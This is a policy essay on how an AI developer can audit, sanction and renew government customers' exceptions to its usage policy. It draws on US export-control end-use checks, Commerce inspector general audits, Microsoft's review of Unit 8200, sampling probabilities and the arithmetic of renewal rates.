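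A developer can avoid both limits if, before granting the exception, it negotiates the right to check how the model is used. The customer can reasonably choose the day of a site visit, but it shouldn't be able to decide whether anyone reads the logs or block the review of old sessions when the exception expires. Keeping the right to review for a year after expiry would also let the developer follow up on a complaint from someone who learns only later that the police tracked them.

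### What Blue Lantern's results mean

The State Department publishes annual results for Blue Lantern. The table's fiscal 2022 results come from a summary in the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, a trade newsletter, and the results for the two later years come from summaries by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

| Fiscal year | Checks closed | Unfavourable | Some of what officials found |
|---|---|---|---|
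| 2022 | 226 | 30% | No diversion; 3 unauthorised re-exports or retransfers |
| 2024 | 341 | 36% | 32 refusals to cooperate; 4 unauthorised re-exports or retransfers |
| 2025 | More than 350 | 27% | 55 refusals to cooperate; 5 buyers without secure storage |

State targets its checks, so the table doesn't show that about a third of foreign buyers break the rules. In fiscal 2025, State used a watch list of about 295,000 names to flag applications, so it disproportionately checked buyers it already had some reason to doubt. We can't infer from those buyers how the rest behave.

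An unfavourable result also covers much more than misuse. In fiscal 2022 officials rated 67 checks unfavourable but identified only three cases in which someone had passed goods on without permission. In the others, a buyer might have failed to answer or given details that didn't match the application. A buyer that refuses a visit may be hiding a diversion or may just object to American inspectors.

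Changes from year to year are also hard to interpret. The rate fell by nine points between 2024 and 2025. Buyers may have behaved better, or State may have checked more buyers it had less reason to suspect, since it opened about 100 more checks than the year before. In South and Central Asia, the rate rose from 17 to 50 percent, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, but State had opened only about six checks there in fiscal 2024, so one case could move the rate by about 17 points.

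### Two audits of the Commerce Department's checks

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (OIG-26-019, May 2026) examined checks intended to keep US goods out of Russia and Belarus. The bureau did 676 of these checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023. The auditors interviewed the eight specialists who chose the checks and reviewed 157 files, covering all 38 checks rated unfavourable, all 94 rated unverified (the officer couldn't complete the check) and 25 favourable ones selected by judgement.

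The specialists had no common way of choosing which shipments to check. BIS has written guidelines on this, but most of the eight didn't say whether they used them, and one wasn't familiar with them. One specialist searched shipments up to 12 months old, while another searched shipments up to five years old. They worked through millions of shipping records with manual searches and spreadsheets, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". None did a risk assessment or recorded the analysis behind each choice, so BIS can't show that the 676 checks went to the riskiest shipments.

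The central system also lacked shipping records or other evidence for 111 of the 157, or 71 percent. The auditors deliberately took every bad result, so this figure doesn't apply to all 676. When the auditors asked, the specialists found more documents for 79 of the 111, but for seven they found nothing, not even the officer's report of the visit. Supervisors decide the final rating from what is in the system, and a supervisor who sees no photographs or invoices is mostly approving the officer's opinion.

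BIS then failed to act on some of its own findings. Specialists opened no investigative lead for seven of the 38 unfavourable checks. From the 94 unverified checks, BIS never added 15 parties to its internal watch list and added 19 only after the auditors asked. One addition took 706 days. One company, supposedly based in Hong Kong, didn't respond and had no premises there. The officer recommended putting it on the public Unverified List, but nobody nominated it. BIS blamed the missed nomination on staff turnover and the late additions on the workload after the new Russia sanctions.

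BIS replied that almost 20 percent of the checks had come back unfavourable or unverified, which it said showed that they worked. But officers couldn't complete 94 of those 132 checks, and only 38, or about 6 percent of all the checks, found signs of a breach. BIS also declined to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that officers would rush to meet a target. That is a fair worry about any quota, but the auditors pointed out that BIS already sets itself annual targets.

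In June the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General published a second audit, on China and Hong Kong. *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026, OIG-26-021) counted 642 checks after delivery in fiscal 2020 to 2024, against 9.35 million exports, or about one check for every 14,600 exports. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which had objected to a similar one in the Russia audit because most US exports are outside its authority and many, such as farm goods, don't need a security check. The share of sensitive goods that BIS checks must be higher, but neither audit calculates it.

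The auditors' more damaging finding was that BIS had lost track of checks it had already approved. Of the 642, 99 were still open months or years later. Of those, 23 had never taken place, involving goods worth about $1.75 million. The other 76 had been carried out but not closed. Specialists are supposed to submit a favourable result for closure within ten days and a bad one within five, but half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. As a result, 13 checks with bad results hadn't led to a watch-list entry, and five hadn't led to an investigation.

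BIS's managers learned about the backlog from the auditors. Their computer system can't send alerts about overdue checks, so a supervisor has to open each record to find them. BIS accepted both of the audit's recommendations but rejected the conclusion that its enforcement was inadequate, saying that end-use checks are only one part of its enforcement.

A developer with nine exceptions won't have too many records to manage, but it could easily lose track of a check that one busy employee meant to do in March. It can avoid this with little effort by recording, for each check, the reason for choosing it, who must do it, the deadline, and what evidence that person examined. The system should alert the chair of the exceptions committee when a deadline passes. The chair should also see the evidence as well as the rating.

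### Microsoft's review of an Israeli military unit

The closest example of a technology company checking how a government customer uses its product is Microsoft's review of Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store and process vast numbers of intercepted phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank (Human Rights Watch, 2025).

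Microsoft had already looked into the Israeli military's use of its products. In May, after complaints from employees and the public, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and hired an outside firm, and had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms. Microsoft acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

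After the Guardian's article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical consultants, for a second review. The reviewers followed a rule against reading the customer's content. Smith, the company's president, wrote to employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that they had instead examined business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages. These records contained evidence about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's report. On 25 September, seven weeks after the article, Microsoft announced that it had disabled specified subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services.

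Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* adds that the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. Microsoft completed the inquiry on 4 June 2026 with its factual findings unchanged, according to a Guardian report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

A supplier can find enough evidence in its own business records to act against a military customer. But billing records can show how much storage a customer used and where, but not whether the files hold intercepted calls. That information came from the journalists' sources, and Smith acknowledged that some of them "had information we could not access". The first review, which had no such precise allegation to test, cleared the customer. A developer that checks only business records should treat a clean result as weak evidence of compliance.

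The review was also too slow to stop the data from leaving. According to a Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit appears to have moved its stored calls out of the Netherlands within days of the article, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud. An AI customer can switch to a rival's model just as quickly. The developer should preserve its logs on the day it receives a credible allegation, before deciding whether it is true.

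Business records are a useful first check for an AI developer, especially when a customer won't let anyone read its queries. The number of queries, when they are sent, the size of the files and the number of active accounts reveal little about any investigation. If the anti-trafficking unit's 30 analysts normally send 400 queries a day and then send 40,000 overnight, the developer should ask why. The cause may be a large new case, so the developer needs a way to look further before it accuses anyone.

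In the weeks after 7 October 2023, Microsoft gave the Israeli government limited emergency support beyond its normal commercial terms to help rescue hostages. It approved some requests and refused others. Microsoft says it did this with significant oversight, but neither of its public accounts gives the number of requests it refused or the reasons.

### How many sessions to read

When somebody can read the content, the next problem is how much of it to read. A little probability helps here. Let *v* be the share of sessions that break the terms of the exception, and *s* the share of those that a reviewer would recognise as breaches. One randomly chosen session then has a probability of *vs* of exposing a breach, and 1 − *vs* of exposing nothing. If the reviewer reads *n* sessions chosen independently, the chance that all of them expose nothing is (1 − *vs*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least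 one breach is therefore

1 − (1 − *vs*)ⁿ

The table applies this to a unit that breaks the terms in 2 percent of its sessions.

| Sessions read | Reviewer recognises every breach (*s* = 1) | Reviewer recognises half (*s* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 50 | 64% | 39% |
| 150 | 95% | 78% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 95% |

Reviewing ten sessions a quarter would usually miss a unit that breaks the rules in one session in fifty, though it might look like a serious commitment in a contract. A reviewer who reads 150 sessions will probably catch the unit. One who recognizes only half the breaches has to read twice as many sessions to have the same chance of catching it.

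The chance that a reviewer recognises a breach when reading it, *s*, is probably well below 1, because a search under a genuine court-order number looks fine unless the reviewer opens the order and checks that it names the person searched for. The developer can estimate *s* by adding invented breaches to the sessions under review and counting how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches six out of twenty, giving reviewers access to the court orders will help more than giving them more sessions to read.

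Finding no breaches in a sample doesn't prove that the unit is following the terms. Even with a perfect reviewer, a unit that breaks the terms in 2 percent of its sessions has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 150 checks unnoticed. If the reviewer recognises only half the breaches, a unit that breaks the terms in 4 percent of its sessions has the same chance, and for a unit that runs 50,000 sessions in six months, that is 2,000 sessions.

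Random sampling works in these examples because the breaches are common. It fails when the breach is one rare operation, which could do more harm than a thousand careless sessions. Suppose that the same unit follows the rules in all but five of its 50,000 sessions, and that in those five, on a single afternoon, an analyst traces a journalist's source for a minister. Then *v* is 0.01 percent, and 150 random checks have about a 1.5 percent chance of finding anything, even with a perfect reviewer. For a 95 percent chance, the reviewer would have to read about 22,500 sessions, or 45 percent of the total.

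BIS has the same difficulty on a larger scale. If 1,000 of the 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong had gone to a forbidden user, 642 random checks would have had about a 7 percent chance of including any of them. BIS has to target its checks, so it matters that its specialists had no consistent way to do this.

Targeting helps a developer too. Suppose software flags 500 of the unit's 50,000 sessions because they contain a name that appears in no court order, and the flagged sessions include four of the five bad ones. A reviewer who reads a random 150 of the flagged sessions has a 76 percent chance of opening at least one of the four, and a reviewer who reads all 500 will open all four. But targeting works only if somebody imagines the breach in advance. An analyst who knows what triggers a flag can also avoid it, for instance by persuading a court to add the journalist's name to an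 order on some pretext.

A developer should therefore check both a random sample of sessions and the flagged ones, and report the results separately. The random sample gives an estimate of how often the unit breaks the terms. Reviewing flagged sessions is more likely to catch the rare, serious case, but the breach rate among them will be high for the same reason that Blue Lantern's is. If the developer merges the results, a critic can quote the combined figure as proof of widespread abuse, and next year's figure will rise or fall with the number of flags.

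Neither method is likely to find breaches that look normal in the logs. To find such breaches, the developer depends on people who know what happened, as Microsoft did. Since the review, Microsoft has given its employees a way to report suspected misuse of its technology, anonymously if they wish. A developer could open a similar channel to the customer's staff and to defence lawyers, who may be the first to notice that the police knew something no court order covered. Some reports will be false or malicious, but a report that names a date and an analyst lets a reviewer go straight to five sessions out of 50,000.

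### Who can check classified use

On a classified network, the developer has few realistic choices of reviewer: its own employees with security clearances, a government inspector general or an independent third party.

The developer's cleared staff know the model best, so they would probably have the highest *s*. But like cleared committee members, they can see only what the government allows, and many will have worked for the agencies they are checking. Local staff may also have divided loyalties. Microsoft promised to tighten its oversight of employees who hold clearances from foreign governments. The Decoder (2026), citing the Guardian, reported that Microsoft's investigation had also looked at whether Israeli employees felt torn between the company and the military.

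Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside US government departments, have much stronger powers. They have a legal right to their department's records, and the Commerce audits show that they can find out a lot that managers don't know. But they are slow. The auditors began the Russia audit in November 2023 and published it in May 2026, long after a six-month exception would have expired.

A developer can't order an inspector general to investigate. The Secretary of Defense can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from examining certain sensitive matters, though the Secretary must explain the decision to Congress. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. Some other countries have bodies better suited to checking how a model is used. In Britain, for example, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner regularly inspects how police and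 intelligence agencies use their surveillance powers, and might be willing to inspect their use of an AI model too.

A third-party auditor could be a specialist firm or a small panel of former judges and technical experts, all with clearances. It can work to the exception's timetable and doesn't depend on the sale, though it does depend on whoever hires it. Microsoft, for example, chose Covington for its second review and published its own summary of the result. If the developer and the customer choose the auditor together and agree on a fixed fee for the whole exception, neither can easily replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes. A small developer may find the cost hard to justify for a single contract.

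For most classified exceptions, a jointly chosen third party is better suited to routine checks than the developer's cleared staff or the inspector general. The developer's cleared staff can write the rules for flagging sessions and plant the test breaches, and the inspector general should receive any finding that the agency refuses to explain. The custodian who holds the sealed copy of the logs needs permission to open it for each scheduled sample, so the contract should list these samples among the agreed reasons for opening it. Questions asked on a fixed schedule are also less alarming than Anthropic's unplanned one about the Venezuela operation, because the agency expects them and knows that every customer gets them.

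The auditor can report to the developer without revealing secrets. On one unclassified page, the auditor could list how many random and flagged sessions they read, how many broke the terms, which terms were broken, and how many sessions the agency withheld. The contract should specify what happens if the agency withholds any.

Suppose the auditor draws 150 random sessions, the agency withholds 40 of them as too sensitive, and the other 110 are clean. The developer can't treat the 110 as a smaller random sample, because the agency chose which sessions to withhold, and if it had a breach to hide, it would have withheld those sessions first. A second cleared auditor whom the agency accepts for that operation could read the 40. If the agency accepts nobody, the developer should record the check as unverified.

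## Responding to breaches and deciding renewals

An agency that loses nothing by blocking a check has little reason to allow the next one. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had this problem in China for more than two years before it attached a consequence to blocked checks in October 2022. A developer can copy that consequence but lacks most of export authorities' other powers.

### How export authorities respond

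An exporter that discovers its own violation can report it to BIS and expect a smaller penalty. Axelrod (2023), who ran BIS's enforcement arm at the time, told senators that an exporter that finds a significant violation and chooses not to report it can now expect a larger penalty. For minor violations, BIS may send a warning letter or settle without a fine.

Serious violations can be expensive. Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling millions of hard drives to the Chinese company Huawei, more than double its profit on the sales. It also accepted a suspended five-year export ban, which BIS can activate if Seagate breaks key terms of the settlement. But the law caps fines at twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Peters (2026), the current head of enforcement, told Congress that this cap is too low to deter violations. Lokmat Times' *US warns of AI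 chip smuggling fueling China's military push* (2026) reports that Peters suggested starting at four times the transaction's value, but cautioned against discouraging companies from reporting their own violations.

The Chinese telecoms company ZTE faced most of the remaining measures. In 2017 it admitted illegally shipping US equipment to Iran and accepted a suspended ban on receiving US goods. A year later BIS found that ZTE had paid full bonuses to employees it claimed to have disciplined, and activated the ban. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks. To get the ban lifted, it paid another $1 billion, replaced its board and accepted ten years of oversight by compliance monitors chosen by BIS. President Trump had meanwhile said publicly that he wanted ZTE back in business, so the ban, the harshest of these measures, lasted about three months.

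BIS can also suspend or revoke a licence without notice, or put a foreign buyer on a public list that restricts what the buyer may receive.

### The 2022 rule on blocked checks

The Unverified List names companies whose legitimacy the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) couldn't confirm through an end-use check, and exporters can't use licence exceptions to supply them. The Entity List is harsher, because exporters need a licence for everything that a company's entry specifies. BIS's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) made a foreign government's sustained failure to cooperate with checks a ground for moving a company from the Unverified List to the Entity List.

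A memorandum issued the same day set the deadlines. If a government didn't allow a check within 60 days of the request, BIS could put the company on the Unverified List. After another 60 days, BIS could start moving the company to the Entity List. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* pointed out that a company could go through both steps in little more than four months because of its government's actions.

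Before the announcement, China had allowed no checks for over two years, according to Kurland (2024), then Axelrod's deputy. BIS completed more than 90 in the seven months after it and more than 130 in the first year. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General counted 62 post-delivery checks in mainland China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2022, presumably almost all in Hong Kong. It counted 238 in fiscal 2023, which began six days before the new policy, and 174 in fiscal 2024.

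Companies could also get off the Unverified List quickly. BIS removed 25 of 28 companies after checks in late 2022, Shepardson reported for Reuters. A Chinese official who allowed a visit could therefore expect a local manufacturer to benefit within months.

Other things changed besides the rule. The Star's *Senior US official praises China's cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024) reports that Axelrod himself dated the improvement from the end of China's coronavirus lockdowns. That probably explains some of the later checks, since inspectors could travel again, but it doesn't explain the first signs of cooperation. On 6 December 2022, the day before China dropped most of its restrictions, BIS's head, Alan Estevez, was already describing a "change in attitude" at the Chinese commerce ministry, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks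 in China* (2022). But Estevez added that BIS had seen such changes before. BIS had also announced sweeping controls on chip exports on the same day as the new policy, which gave China other reasons to avoid a further quarrel.

More checks aren't necessarily effective. Coonen (2023), a former Pentagon analyst, told a House committee nine months after the rule that the United States still couldn't verify how technology sent to China was ultimately used. But the rule seems to have had no such effect on Russia, where BIS eventually moved every company on the Unverified List to the Entity List. The threat was probably one cause of China's cooperation, because China could still lose access to American goods.

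BIS has since made the threat less believable. Koren reports in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* that the Commerce Department paused export-control actions affecting China after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in October 2025. The department also suspended a rule that had extended the Entity List to an estimated 20,000 Chinese affiliates of listed companies, and in November 2026 it extended that suspension to 10 January 2027. By June 2026, BIS had added no one to the Entity List for eight months. Kurland, who had left the department, told Malay Mail (2026) that trade policy was overshadowing a critical tool. China may still be cooperating with checks. Peters said in February that he had "not yet seen evidence" of long delays to them.

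BIS's staff also applied the consequence unevenly. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that none of the 29 Russia-related checks that officers couldn't complete in fiscal 2022 led to an addition to the Unverified List, and only 8 of 65 did in fiscal 2023. Listing was optional, but specialists admitted that they should have nominated parties in 19 of the cases. A developer should build the consequence into the customer's account, so that it takes effect on the due date without a nomination or a meeting.

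### What a company can do to a state

A developer can't fine a ministry, subpoena its files or prosecute its staff. It could write a penalty into the contract, but courts tend to compare such sums with the developer's own loss, which is almost nothing when the police use its model to track a stranger. Cutting off access is also a weaker threat than it was against ZTE, which gave in to the US government because it couldn't replace American parts. The Pentagon can turn to another AI company.

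These measures remain, from mildest to most severe:

- narrowing the exception, for instance by removing users or a source of data
- restoring the default safeguards, so that the model again refuses the excepted task
- refusing to renew the exception or to supply new models
- telling an inspector general or a legislature, where the law permits
- ending the contract

Withholding new models is the response to a breach that most resembles the Entity List. The customer keeps its current model but knows it will fall behind without newer ones. Nobody loses a working system during an operation, so a developer can carry out the threat even when relations are bad. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, though, the Pentagon could treat an unexpected refusal to update a model as another supply chain risk. The contract should therefore state that the developer may withhold new models and which breach would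 lead it to do so.

Reporting a breach to a watchdog can be complicated. US law protects defence contractors' employees who tell an inspector general or a member of Congress about an abuse of authority connected with a contract. But classified evidence can go only to people authorised to receive it, and separate rules cover the intelligence agencies. The inspector general may also find that the agency broke no law, since a developer's conditions can be stricter than the law. If the agency has signed those conditions, the inspector general can investigate whether it broke them.

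### Whether OpenAI could end its contract during a war

When OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement, it said that it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, "as with any contract", and that it didn't expect this to happen. That comparison is too reassuring, because under standard federal terms a supplier usually has to keep working until a dispute is resolved, while the government can end the contract whenever it chooses. OpenAI may have negotiated better terms, but it has published no termination clause.

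If OpenAI's cleared staff learned in the third week of a war that one command had been searching purchased records of Americans' locations, ending the contract would also take the model away from people planning rescues and supply flights. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to replace Claude, and it would be unlikely to replace OpenAI's model faster in wartime. It could exclude OpenAI as it excluded Anthropic, or try to compel supply under the Defense Production Act. OpenAI couldn't explain its decision to the public because the evidence would be classified. Its board would almost certainly wait until the war ended to act, and the command's lawyers would expect that.

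OpenAI could terminate the contract more easily in peacetime if a rival's model were ready to take over, but the Pentagon would then lose less. OpenAI should still keep the right to terminate, or it could have to go on serving a customer that had openly abandoned the agreement. If one command breaches the agreement, a better threat is to block that command's searches and leave everyone else's access alone. OpenAI says it runs the safeguards itself, so it may be able to do this if the unpublished terms allow it.

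### A graduated response

The developer and the customer should agree on the response to a breach before one happens. The table applies one to the anti-trafficking unit.

| | Honest error | Unapproved expansion | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | An analyst mistypes a name and searches for the wrong person | The unit starts using the model on drug cases | A supervisor invents court-order numbers to hide searches |
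| Immediate step | Written notice; no loss of access | Block the new use at once | Block the accounts involved; pause the exception after 72 hours |
| Customer's deadline | 48 hours to delete the results, 10 working days to explain | 10 working days to list every affected search | 10 working days to produce the real records |
| If the customer meets it | The exception continues | The exception continues with fewer users; drug cases need a new request | The exception ends; the unit may apply again after a year |
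| If it doesn't | Treat the breach as unapproved expansion | Restore default safeguards | Also withhold new models and inform the inspector general |

The categories should depend on what the unit did, because a developer can rarely prove what an analyst intended. An error counts as honest if the unit reports it, or admits it when asked, and then stops and doesn't repeat it. Three similar errors in six months count as expansion, whatever the explanation. Where two responses are possible, a unit that reports itself within five working days should get the milder one, as with BIS's policy on disclosure. Otherwise, a supervisor who finds an improper search has good reason not to report it.

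Leniency toward honest errors can harm the person searched. An error can put an innocent person's name in front of a prosecutor, and deleting the search from the unit's system won't remove the name from the case file. The unit should therefore also have to correct every report that used the result. If someone has already been detained because of it, the committee should review the exception at once, even if everyone involved acted in good faith.

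Blocked checks need a separate timetable. BIS's two 60-day periods would take up about two-thirds of a six-month exception, so 15 days for each step is more suitable. If the unit hasn't allowed the check after 15 days, the developer stops it from opening new cases under the exception. After 30 days, the developer restores the default safeguards. It does this without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, and access resumes when the auditor finishes the check. This may punish willing analysts for their ministry's refusal, as the 2022 rule punished companies for their government's refusal. But the developer can't confirm compliance without the check, whoever blocked it.

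Pauses of the whole exception still wait until any declared operation ends.

### When the facts are classified

Courts may be unable to help with a breach that involves secrets. In 1991 the US Navy cancelled a stealth aircraft and demanded that the contractors return $1.35 billion. The contractors replied that the government had withheld information they needed, but the courts couldn't test that claim without exposing state secrets. After 20 years of litigation, the Supreme Court in effect let each side keep what it already had. In a similar dispute, a developer would want to be hosting the model so that it could cut off access itself.

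When they sign, the parties can also name a referee, such as a retired judge with the necessary clearances, and a substitute. The referee hears both sides, reads the classified records and, within 20 working days, issues one of three unclassified findings: breach, no breach or unable to tell. Until then, the disputed use stays paused, but the unit can keep using the model for ordinary work.

If the agency won't show the referee the records, the finding should be "unable to tell", and the pause should continue. An agency will object that this lets the developer stop a programme with an accusation the agency can't answer because of secrecy. The agency therefore needs a say in choosing the referee, and the referee should be able to lift the pause within two days if the developer has no specific evidence. Governments may also refuse to let an outsider bind them. The contract can avoid this by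 using the finding only to decide whether the developer must restore access, not whether officials broke the law.

Getting an exception back after concealment should be harder than getting it the first time. BIS's interagency committee adds a company to the Entity List by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote. A developer's five-member committee could require four votes to restore an exception, instead of the usual three.

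### Renewing an exception

Letting an exception renew automatically unless someone objects is the easiest option. It spares the customer a gap in service and the reviewers some work, but a six-month permission becomes permanent once everyone is too busy to object. The developer then loses the expiry date, which is its most dependable condition.

Reviewing the original file again is somewhat better, since a person at least has to sign. But that file contains the customer's predictions about a use that has been running for months. It can't show that the unit needed only 12 of its 30 logins, or that most of the leads were useless.

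A new application would reveal all this. ITAR takes roughly this approach. A licence lasts up to four years, and an exporter with goods left to ship must then file a new application that refers to the old one. But if an AI exception expires every six months, requiring a full application each time would take reviewers' time away from new requests, and agencies would start asking for longer terms to avoid the paperwork.

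A short new application is probably the best compromise, with a full dossier every second year. The customer explains what has changed, what it achieved with the model and why it still needs the exception. The developer adds the audit results, any breaches and the current state of the safeguards. The committee then decides whether it would grant the exception today, counting a tie or a missing answer as a no.

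The unit should apply for renewal 60 days before the exception expires, to leave time for the ordinary 30-day review and an appeal. By then it may have moved staff to other work because the model was doing their old work, so a refusal will disrupt it more than one at the start would have. If the developer refuses, it can give the unit 30 days to finish open cases without taking new ones. Because every customer eventually comes to depend on the model, the developer shouldn't renew for that reason alone.

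### What should reopen an exception early

Some changes can't wait for the expiry date. At the event where Estevez spoke, Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS proposed that BIS's systems alert it automatically when something undermines a licence it has already approved, such as a Russian company buying the licence holder, Export Compliance Daily reported. A developer can write similar triggers into the exception and require the customer to report them within ten days:

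- A new model generation. The exception doesn't cover the new model until the committee approves it.
- A change in the law. The contract's own terms on stricter and looser laws apply.
- A change of government, or of the unit's mandate or oversight. The committee reviews the exception within 30 days, and use continues meanwhile.
- A new contractor, or a new owner of an existing one. The contractor gets no access until the developer has vetted it.
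- A new use, data source or group of people affected. The customer applies for it separately.
- A merger or change of name. Koren describes a company on the Entity List that renamed itself twice, and BIS had to amend its entry each time.

A change of government is the most delicate trigger. A company that suspended police use after every election would seem to be choosing which voters to trust. It can avoid most of that by keeping the exception in force during the review, provided it holds a review after every election and checks the same things each time. These include whether the court that approves searches still sits and whether anyone has dismissed the inspector who read the logs. If nothing has changed, the review can take an afternoon.

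### The same words with a stronger model

A new model can change what an exception permits even if the exception's wording stays the same. When the committee approved the anti-trafficking unit's request, the model answered one question at a time, and an analyst had to decide whom to ask about next. The analysts' working hours therefore limited how many people the unit could examine, although nobody had written that limit down.

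Suppose the unit runs 400 queries a day, the most its exception allows, and each query is about one person. A later model can work through the phone records by itself and profile 500 people in response to a single query, so the same cap now allows 200,000 profiles a day. The end use is still "linking suspects, vehicles and addresses", and a court order still covers each case, because the order extends to everyone who called a suspect. The newer model may also infer from the same records who is ill, who is having an affair and who attends which mosque, and the committee never considered whether the police should know those things.

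Limits on what happens to people are less likely to become outdated than limits on the software. A cap of 400 people examined per day and a ban on inferring religion or health mean the same thing with any model. But drafters can't foresee every new ability, so the exception still needs its limit on the model version.

A long review also delays fixes to the model, and developers release models too often for the committee to review each one in full. The developer can instead rerun the original sample tasks on the new model, along with a few forbidden tasks and an open-ended instruction telling the model to find out everything it can. If the new model only does the approved task more accurately, the committee's chair could approve the switch within five days. If it can now also do the analyst's part of the job, the unit is asking for a different permission and should file a new request.

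## Measuring whether exceptions are replacing the rule

Even if a committee decides every exception request sensibly, the usage policy can end up restricting almost no government customers. The committee reviews requests one at a time, and no single request shows how many exceptions are already in force.

The United States had this problem with the tariffs it placed on steel and aluminium in March 2018. Importers could ask BIS, which also ran export licensing, for exceptions, called exclusions, which usually lasted a year. GAO's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2023) counted about 207,000 exclusions in the first three and a half years, and American producers feared that they were undermining the tariffs. The producers may have been wrong, because importers used only a small proportion of the quantities BIS had approved, and an earlier audit, GAO's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2020), found that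 imports of the covered products had fallen after an initial surge. But the Commerce Department couldn't settle the argument, because it had made nobody responsible for regularly reviewing what the tariffs achieved. President Trump abolished the exclusion process in February 2025.

A developer should therefore put someone in charge of looking at all its exceptions together, and do so before it grants the first one.

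### How exceptions spread

One approval makes the next one harder to refuse. By December 2020 BIS had approved requests for some metal products many times without an objection from any American producer. It then published 123 general exclusions for such products, which any importer could use in any quantity. This saved a lot of pointless paperwork, but it also extended the earlier approvals to importers that BIS had never examined. A year later BIS withdrew 30 of the exclusions. Similarly, when a developer grants an exception to one police force, the next force expects at least as much, even if no court supervises its searches.

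Class exceptions can also outgrow their original purpose. When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, it gave the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix a year's permission to keep equipping their factories there. At the first renewal, in 2023, it made the permission indefinite. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revoked such authorisations in 2025 and now requires licences, which also control the factories' capacity and level of technology. BIS calls the old arrangement a "loophole", though the government had granted the permission openly to companies from an allied country.

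Definitions can widen without the public knowing. US law let the government obtain business records "relevant" to an investigation. In 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret to approve US intelligence surveillance, accepted that this could cover the records of nearly every call that some phone companies handled, since investigators might find something useful among them. The court renewed the permission about every 90 days, but did not write an opinion explaining the legal basis until August 2013, after Edward Snowden had revealed the programme. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the law had never authorised the programme.

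In 2009 a surveillance court judge restricted searches of the records after learning that the National Security Agency had broken the court's rules. But a judge who renews an order every three months tends to ask whether the agency has followed it, and may never re-examine whether the first judge read the law correctly. Similarly, if "trafficking" has gradually come to include all organised crime, a committee renewing the anti-trafficking unit's exception could miss the change by checking only whether the unit has followed the exception's terms.

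Emergency permissions last because extending one is easier than making a permanent decision. The statute behind the Export Administration Regulations expired in August 2001. President George W. Bush declared a national emergency to keep the regulations in force, and presidents extended it every year until Congress passed a new statute 17 years later, in 2018. Exporters needed rules of some kind, and nobody was deceived, but a temporary measure had become the long-term arrangement. A 72-hour limit on urgent AI exceptions prevents this only if the developer also notices when a customer declares the same emergency again under another name.

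Finally, the rule-maker can change the rule to match what is already happening. In October 2001 Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some Americans' international communications without the warrants that surveillance law required. The New York Times revealed the programme in 2005, and in 2007 and 2008 Congress changed the law to permit much of the same collection without individual warrants. Congress at least debated the change in public and gave the surveillance court a role in approving the general procedures. A developer can rewrite its usage policy in an afternoon without either safeguard. Its customers then no longer need exceptions, so the number of exceptions falls because the prohibition is gone. OpenAI removed its ban on military uses, for example, so customers no longer need exceptions to it.

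### Why renewals matter more than new approvals

Suppose each exception lasts a year. Every year the committee grants *g* new exceptions and renews a share *r* of those that expire. If *N* exceptions are in force this year, next year there will be *rN* + *g*. The number stops changing when *N* = *rN* + *g*, which gives

*N* = *g* / (1 − *r*)

The table starts from a developer with no exceptions.

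| New exceptions a year | Share renewed | In force after 5 years | Number in force eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 95% | 81 | 360 |
| 9 | 95% | 41 | 180 |
| 18 | 90% | 74 | 180 |
| 18 | 50% | 35 | 36 |

The committee can halve the eventual total either by halving the number of new exceptions or by ending one exception in ten at renewal instead of one in twenty. If it renews only half, the total falls from 360 to 36. The average exception lasts 1/(1 − *r*) years, where *r* is the renewal rate, so at a 95% renewal rate a one-year exception lasts 20 years on average.

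The growth is slow enough to miss. At a 95% renewal rate, the developer has 81 exceptions after five years, less than a quarter of the eventual total, and an auditor could easily attribute the increase to demand. Near the eventual total, the committee would handle 342 renewals a year and only 18 new requests. Renewals need at least as much scrutiny as new requests because they determine how many exceptions exist, and reviewers who spend most of their time on new requests are neglecting them.

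Precedent increases the total further. If every 100 exceptions in force lead to three additional new ones each year, because other agencies ask for the same thing, the formula becomes *g* / (1 − *r* − 0.03). With 18 other new exceptions a year and a 95% renewal rate, the eventual total rises from 360 to 900. If every 100 lead to five more, the total keeps growing without limit. At a 50% renewal rate, three more per 100 raise the total only from 36 to about 38.

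Shorter terms help only if the committee stays just as strict at each renewal. With six-month terms, nine new exceptions every half-year and a 95% renewal rate, the total settles at 180. If the more frequent paperwork makes reviewers careless and the renewal rate rises to 97.5%, the total goes back to 360.

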